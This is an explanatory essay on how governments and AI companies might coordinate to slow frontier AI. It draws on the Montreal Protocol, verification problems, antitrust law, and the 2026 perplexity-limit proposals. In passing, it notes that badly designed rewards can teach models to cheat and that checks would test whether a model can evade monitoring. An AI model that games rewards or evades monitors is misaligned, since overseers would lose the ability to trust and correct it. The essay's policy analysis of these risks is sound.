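The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used such a penalty to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty began as a conditional pledge, because it took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from most non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and supplies.

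The treaty also made joining cheaper. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million more if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. Chemical companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes to sell in place of CFCs. Every country eventually joined, and together they have ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls.

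The economist Scott Barrett has spent decades explaining why this treaty worked and climate treaties struggled. No world government can force a country to keep a promise, so he argues that a treaty has to make joining and complying worthwhile for each country. The United States had an unusually strong reason to cut CFCs. Barrett cites an official 1988 estimate that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion by acting alone, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The trade limits were also credible because they stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

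The Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) had no comparable penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing the next target. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Replacing fossil fuels also cost far more than replacing CFCs. Few countries would have believed a threat of a broad trade ban, because almost every traded product takes energy to make and the ban would have hurt the members themselves.

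With AI, as with CFCs, a few suppliers control something everyone needs. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to outsiders. But chip companies would lose sales, whereas DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. Existing AI models are a reasonable substitute for stronger ones in many commercial uses, but a government that fears a rival's army may not accept them. There is also no agreed estimate that any country would gain by restraining itself alone.

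Uncertainty about the danger also makes agreement harder. In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten players had to contribute enough money to avert a large loss. Groups that knew how much was enough usually succeeded. Groups that knew only a range for the amount almost always failed, because nobody could tell whether one more contribution would matter. AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it.

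Outsiders might gain less than the ten-firm example suggests if they depend on the leaders' progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too, which strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for a treaty.

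Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks an American slowdown can't provide enough time, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. He wants them to resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as they can without losing. The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take. If six extra months were enough, the United States might not need an agreement with China.

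### What would inspectors have to see?

Suppose a firm that signs the pact and cheats gets a payoff of 6 if nobody notices, but 0 if inspectors catch it, because the pact then collapses. A firm that complies gets 4, so cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying only if the chance of detection is above one third. Inspectors must also avoid false alarms. If each of ten honest firms has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused each year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will be accused in a given year.

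Members of the Montreal Protocol could detect cheating by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although no country admitted making it. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

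An agreement to limit AI training would require inspectors to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether anyone is developing training methods that need fewer of them. Barnett points out that each government would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which might mean opening military data centres to foreigners. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips. To monitor research, he suggests regularly interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the field. A government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing, but interviews would lose most of their value if AI systems did the research.

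In late 2026, satellites can find large data centres but can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An evaluator inside a company can learn much more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interview its researchers and see unreleased models' test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, so this is encouraging evidence that inspectors can discover things a company might prefer to hide.

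However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. A treaty would face the same difficulty, because evidence that one party is complying could help another to cheat. Inspectors who could read the evidence but not take it away would solve part of the problem, if both sides trusted them.

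Companies' announcements are much weaker evidence. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It still argues that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already reported a delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can discourage some lies, but it doesn't give rivals a way to check the dates.

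### Paying those who would lose

If a limit would leave one party worse off, the others can pay it to agree. Suppose the ten-signature pact would leave one firm 3 worse off. The other nine could pay it a total of 4, leaving it 1 ahead, and each would still keep more than 3.5 of its own gain.

Money can also flow from AI companies to people who might otherwise try to stop them. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. If such a fund owned 10% of AI companies worth $5 trillion and received 2% a year in dividends, it would collect $10 billion a year, or about $77 for each of 130 million households. It would collect nothing in years when the companies reinvested all their profits. The payments would not replace a lost salary, so displaced workers would also need retraining or income support.

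People who accept such a bargain have to trust that the payments will continue after they have given up their power to block AI. Past programmes give them reason to doubt this. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 1962 the US government started a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but the programme stopped accepting new applications in 2022, even though the trade continued.

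A promise of future payments is safer if recipients can sell it for cash right away. In 2004, Congress abolished the quotas that had propped up tobacco prices and promised quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by tobacco companies. Recipients could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum, so cancelling the payments later would have angered banks as well as farmers. Governments could offer translators or radiologists the same kind of payments if they accept the spread of AI in their work.

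Political conduct affects credibility too. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's April document was a real improvement on its earlier ones, but pointed to OpenAI executives' support for the super PAC network Leading the Future.

Public stakes in AI companies would also give every household a reason to oppose limits on those companies, as some households already have through their pension savings. A fund that invested in the whole economy would largely avoid this problem.

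### Could AI help them find terms?

When parties dispute only the terms of a limit, AI might help them find wording they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, in small groups that discussed political questions such as the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picked the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

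Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Unlike these volunteers, government negotiators have orders from home and secrets to keep.

Later projects have tested AI on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's software sorted the ideas. More than 2,300 ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which AI agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents reached more deals, while domineering ones were good at claiming a large share for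 themselves.

These tools suit the battle of the sexes better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a well-drafted compromise doesn't stop either side from cheating. The company that makes the mediator may also have an interest in the result. Google, for instance, would be subject to any serious limit on AI, so governments would be unwise to let its model draft such a limit unless they could inspect how the model chose between drafts.

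### When the law forbids rivals to agree

AI companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay new products can look very much like such an agreement, because customers may have to keep paying for an old model when competition would have given them a better one.

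Good motives are not always a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Even a conditional pledge could be risky. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would end a price war.

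In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government that month for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

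The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking protection from competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need an exemption to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

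Both sides have a point, because "safety cooperation" covers different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that American authorities have accepted since 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyber threats. That policy doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a slowdown requires. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law was clear enough.

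A law that imposes the limit avoids most of this problem. If Congress orders every developer to wait before using a new model, the developers don't have to agree among themselves. American companies can also lobby jointly for such a law, since the courts generally protect joint petitions to the government. Competition law therefore gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a reason to support regulation instead of private agreements.

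### The September accord

President Trump has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee these measures. They also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

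Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord sets no limit on capability and no penalty for breaking a promise or staying out. It might still help rivals agree on limits later, since a company that already has an outside auditor will find it easier to prove that it is keeping to a limit.

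### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. They would commit not to go below an agreed level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models.

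Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI endorsed this approach on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They wrote that in September OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, without knowing whether its rivals were applying similar standards. Their complaint fits an assurance game, in which each player would hold back if the others did.

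The OpenAI chief scientist's proposal doesn't bind anyone yet. It calls for every leading developer to be willing to make the commitment, but doesn't specify what happens to one that refuses. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), it also doesn't specify the first limit, the safety milestone or the verifier.

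Rivals would need to agree on any limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, negotiators would have about four months before the measure reached a limit set 0.05 below its present level, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

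Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI tests its models on text from its own codebase and other developers use different tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying the scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers, according to Mint's *Explained*.

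Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, which can make it far more capable without changing its score.

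The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability on an index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the score, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A cap on computation might also miss the models it is meant to restrict, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training.

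Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These checks would describe the danger better than a single score, but they would be harder to turn into a treaty because each rival would have more room to argue that it had complied.

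Kaplan's reply covers measurement but not who would have to follow the limits, which Amodei had addressed four days earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law for all leading American developers because a single one that didn't comply could endanger the public. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could block models whose safety had not kept pace with their capability. He proposed no specific thresholds. For foreign rivals, he would keep export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres.

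Of the companies' plans, Amodei's is closest to the Montreal Protocol because it combines a binding rule with a penalty for outsiders. But outsiders could escape the Protocol's trade limits by joining, while export controls that continue whatever China does give China no reason to accept a limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, objects instead that slowing down is not enough.

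### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to make the agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a Manchester Compact under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good.

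None of these is yet a measurable limit, though the proposed standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami may make them more exact. This will be hard. The institute told Burnham that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work for much more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

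The G20 works by consensus, so any member could insist on weaker terms for the Compact, as in the ten-signature pact. Unlike that pact, the Compact would create no legal obligation, because G20 declarations are not binding. Burnham has not said what would happen to countries that refuse. The G20 also does not include Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said the world couldn't wait that long to act. If OpenAI's models keep improving at their 2026 rate, their log-perplexity will fall by about 0.15 before the summit, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

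Governments could avoid the veto that each G20 member has by adapting a rule from the Montreal Protocol, so that a treaty took effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had joined. Chip-making countries could then refuse to supply countries that stayed out. But by most estimates the United States has well over half of that computing power, so it could still block the treaty by not joining.
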